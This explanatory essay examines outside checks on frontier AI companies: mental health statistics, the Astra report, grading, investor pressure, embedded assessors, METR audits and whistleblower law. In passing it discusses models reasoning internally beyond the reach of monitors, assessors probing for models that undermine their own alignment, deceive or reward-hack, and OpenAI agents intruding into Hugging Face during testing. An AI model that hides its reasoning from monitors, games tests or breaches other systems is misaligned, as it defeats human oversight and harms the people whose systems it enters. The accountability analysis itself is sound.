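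All three improved, and the clinicians also found improvements on suicide and emotional reliance. This is evidence that the new model behaved better, and Adler's complaint about missing comparisons applies to the number of users in trouble, not to the model's responses. Still, OpenAI chose the desired behavior and ran the tests, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI also gave the 65 percent reduction without a starting rate. A reduction of that size would leave ChatGPT responding badly in 3.5 percent of these conversations if it started at 10 percent, but in 14 percent if it started at 40 percent.

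A useful quarterly report would state that share, along with the number of users affected and the detector's error rates. OpenAI warned that its future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones because its methods would change. It could deal with this by running the old and new detectors on the same sample of conversations whenever it switches, and publishing both results.

In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Platformer credited OpenAI for publishing at all and hoped for updated figures within six months or a year. Four months later, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health and a planned feature that would alert a contact chosen by the user. It gave no new rates but reported that weekly users had passed 900 million. If the rate were still 0.07 percent, that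 would be 630,000 people. OpenAI has also said that its estimates "may significantly change as we learn more", according to the Pulitzer Center. In May 2026 it described further work on recognizing risks that become clear only as a conversation continues, for now limited to self-harm and harm to others.

Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. He is one of a group of plaintiffs who allege that ChatGPT caused mental health crises and deaths. A California court has since coordinated a number of such cases. Lawsuits may reveal records that OpenAI wouldn't publish on its own, but they are a slow way to learn whether a product is safe.

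### The Astra report

In September 2026, outsiders had to judge the design of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model from a news story. The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra to do part of its reasoning internally, without writing it out as text. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor that text for signs that a model is about to do something it shouldn't. Astra's design saves computing power but could make the model harder to monitor.

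Adler, who now runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company cared deeply about monitoring its models' reasoning. He and several colleagues criticized The Information for causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki promised more details later (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*).

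Adler was right to make his criticism conditional, since he couldn't inspect the design. Pachocki's answer may be accurate, but it was also a self-report. To judge it, outsiders would need two things that OpenAI could have published before anyone asked: how much of Astra's reasoning is unwritten, and whether monitors catch as much misbehavior in Astra as in a model of the older design.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, with proper technical specifications, for keeping models' reasoning readable.

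## What outside checks does he propose, and what have companies done?

### Lifting the floor

Kokotajlo asked Pachocki for a standard on one technique, whereas Adler wants minimum practices that cover frontier AI safety as a whole, including the minimum testing period. In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, he uses the term "adoption problem" for the challenge of getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices.

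Competition does least to solve this problem when one careless company is enough to cause the harm. Adler warned in May 2025 that AI able to help build bioweapons could soon be available from many developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers have such a model and each one's safeguards have a 95 percent chance of holding. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five sets of safeguards hold is about 77 percent. If the most careful developer raises its chance to 99.9 percent, the combined chance rises only to 81 percent. If all five developers reach 99 percent, it rises to 95 percent.

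Competition works better against harms that grow with the number of users. If the most popular chatbot stops flattering people, most of the harm from flattery disappears, even if a small rival never fixes its product. A legal floor also has drawbacks, because legislators may set it too low and companies can then cite compliance as proof of safety.

Adler remarked in April 2025 that Anthropic had no companion phrase to "race to the top" that stressed the need for regulation. That July, Anthropic proposed legally requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks, name an officer responsible for compliance and confirm before each deployment that they had put the framework into practice. Companies would also have to publish a system card for every new model and for any substantial new capability in an existing one, a rule that would probably have covered Google's Deep Think update. These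 are minimum requirements for disclosure, and each company would still write its own framework and choose how thoroughly to test.

### Safety without trust in the developer

Adler says that people should be able to trust an AI system without trusting its developer, partly because some executives are dishonest. He told Frazier that the heads of the AI companies seem to distrust each other deeply. By his account, people founded OpenAI because they didn't trust Google DeepMind, and others later founded about four organizations because they didn't trust OpenAI. Even well-founded trust in one person may not last, because executives leave and circumstances change.

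OpenAI's charter included a promise that, in the right circumstances, the company would stop competing with a rival that was close to AGI and help it instead. Adler cites this promise as a sign of how seriously OpenAI took the danger of racing in its early years. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether those circumstances had arrived, and no outsider could make it keep the promise.

Adler describes two problems to solve, a scientific problem and the adoption problem. Researchers need techniques that reveal whether a model has the goals its developers intended, or that stop it from acting on other goals. Then everyone has to use them, which is easier if they are cheap and if each company can verify that the others are using them. Without techniques that work, even strict inspectors could only confirm that every company had run the same inadequate test.

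Security may be the easiest place to start, because an outside team can try to break in and report whether it succeeded without relying on the company's word. Adler wants well-funded teams to try to break into the companies' systems, and auditors to examine whether a disloyal employee could steal a model. He says that no frontier company believes it could withstand a determined attempt by the Chinese government.

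### Guidelight AI Standards

In May 2026 Adler founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards with Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Guidelight writes standards for frontier AI companies, including on transparency and capability testing, and grades the companies against them. It published grades for individual companies in August 2026.

Written standards could set the equivalent of the "speed" in Adler's crash-test comparison, such as the number of attempts a model gets at a task. If a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Two companies that allowed different numbers of attempts could therefore report very different results for equally capable models.

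The main limit of Guidelight's method is that a low grade can mean weak practice or weak disclosure, since outsiders can't tell a test that a company never ran from one it didn't publish. The grade still gives a company with thorough tests a reason to publish them, but customers can't tell from the grade alone which model is safer.

A company can also earn a high grade for describing a good procedure that it then follows badly. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The law makes outright lies riskier for companies, but someone still has to discover them.

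### Asking investors about xAI

Grades have no legal force, so they change a company's behavior only if someone it depends on, such as an investor, cares about them. Before SpaceX went public in June 2026, former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits wrote to potential investors about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX had acquired in February. Benzinga's *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks* reports that they thought the market might not be fully accounting for xAI's downsides and asked for more detail before SpaceX issued its prospectus. They wanted to know whether SpaceX would keep competing to build the most advanced AI and, if so, whether it would "adopt the safety and security practices upon which its peers are converging".

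Investors can demand answers that the public can't, and a company that misleads them in a prospectus can face lawsuits. SpaceX disclosed a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around xAI's chatbot, Grok, according to MLex's *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*. But a list of legal risks may not show investors how a company tests its models.

The sale raised $75 billion, the full amount SpaceX had reportedly hoped for, so the letter evidently didn't deter enough buyers to matter. Four days after the listing, another organization, SOC Investment Group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI, including the departure of its co-founders after the acquisition (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026)).

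Investor pressure would have limits even if buyers were more attentive. Shareholders lose money when an accident leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers. But if a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares, and the company could never fully compensate them. A rational investor may therefore accept a risk that the public wouldn't.

### What publication can't do

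Publishing more would address many of Adler's complaints and meet his request for regular mental health reports, but it wouldn't reveal problems that a company hasn't noticed. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Fortune.

Companies also have good reason not to publish some information. A full account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon, and a detailed description of a security system could help someone defeat it. A January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing argues that public transparency alone is not enough, because some of the details needed to judge a company's safety must stay confidential. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, wrote it with more than 30 other researchers and governance experts. Fortune (2026) reported that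 the paper appeared alongside the launch of Brundage's nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

An auditor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion, much as financial auditors do with accounts that shareholders never see. AVERI promotes standards for such audits but doesn't conduct them. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes assurance levels from limited to very high, with auditors getting more access and making more comprehensive assessments at each level. These levels make it harder for a company to present a brief look at one model as a full inspection.

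An auditor with access to internal records could also resolve the ambiguity in Guidelight's grades by checking whether a company skipped a test or ran it but kept it private. The public would then have to trust the auditor, which is an improvement only if the auditor is competent, can see what matters and can publish bad news without the company's approval.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessment validates safety claims and protects against blind spots. Under a June 2026 arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) evaluated the finished model and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's raw reasoning. Less reassuringly, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post,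 but readers couldn't know whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

Outside evaluators have little bargaining power in such cases. METR lists six model evaluations between April 2025 and September 2026, and it did five of them in partnership with the developer. The sixth covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. An evaluator can test a closed model through the public product, but it needs the company's permission to see its raw reasoning or a version without safeguards.

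On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI with the same access as employees. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives companies time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that a company never ran a test it had promised, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

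OpenAI's embedded assessment program began on November 16. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and are to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's protocols also cover disputes, discussions with employees and the timing of publication.

Two of the assessors have described their terms. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months studying models during training, evaluation and internal use. They will look for attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or its successors', and will check whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Adler thinks the period of internal use may be the riskiest. Apollo's access is "scoped", meaning it has agreed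 limits, but OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce wants to know how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Because the review covers the tests themselves, Transluce's staff might catch a gap like the missing sycophancy test before a launch. Someone who tests only the finished model could easily miss such a gap.

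OpenAI's protocols address conflicts of interest with disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period generally stops people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assesses, so that they aren't reviewing a former team or assessing a company they hope to join. Money can also create a conflict. Apollo and Transluce both offer software tools, and an AI company they assess could also become a customer. Disclosure lets readers see such a tie but doesn't remove the temptation to favor a customer.

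Many safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the partners credible and was glad that OpenAI had done this without being forced to, but he agreed that scoped access did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the pilot fulfilled its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was backing away from the pledge.

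Altman had made the pledge in response to a similar one from Anthropic, which fits the idea of a race to the top. But later events support Adler's doubts, because OpenAI could deliver less than it had promised without penalty, and neither pledge bound Google, Meta or xAI.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 work on Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what an outsider with access can find. METR used Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

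An error like this can distort a company's safety planning as well as the historical record. If a company expects its models to reach a dangerous level in 12 months, but progress is twice as fast as it assumes, it has only six months to put safeguards in place. Readers of the August report had no good way to notice the problem because only Anthropic had the relevant data.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up their own work. That reason is plausible, and anyone worried about racing should take it seriously. But the redactions leave the public unable to check METR's estimate, just as it couldn't check Anthropic's. METR's conclusion is still more credible than a self-report because it contradicted the company that gave METR access. A second auditor with the same data could make it more credible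 still, without giving the data to competitors.

Auditors can at least say how much the redactions matter. METR did this at the beginning of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted information important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore rely on the published argument more than they can in the Anthropic case.

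The spring study examined internal models at four companies, which is close to what Adler has asked for, but the companies took part voluntarily. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now gives auditors a method for judging whether a company's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. Any auditor could use the method, but only on a company that agreed to open its records.

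Governments may make such agreement unnecessary. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), although lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. Governments will also need to decide who writes the standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists many standards groups that the company helped found or takes part in. Companies know a lot about how their models fail, but they also have an incentive to favor standards they already meet.

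### Whistleblowers

Employees can sometimes reveal what a company hides from its auditors, but Adler has said little publicly about protecting employees who do. His proposals focus on testing, disclosure and verification.

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on more general laws.

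The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors more broadly. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. OpenAI has published a Raising Concerns Policy for its staff. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would require every covered company to describe how employees can raise concerns about its safety framework and how it protects them from retaliation.
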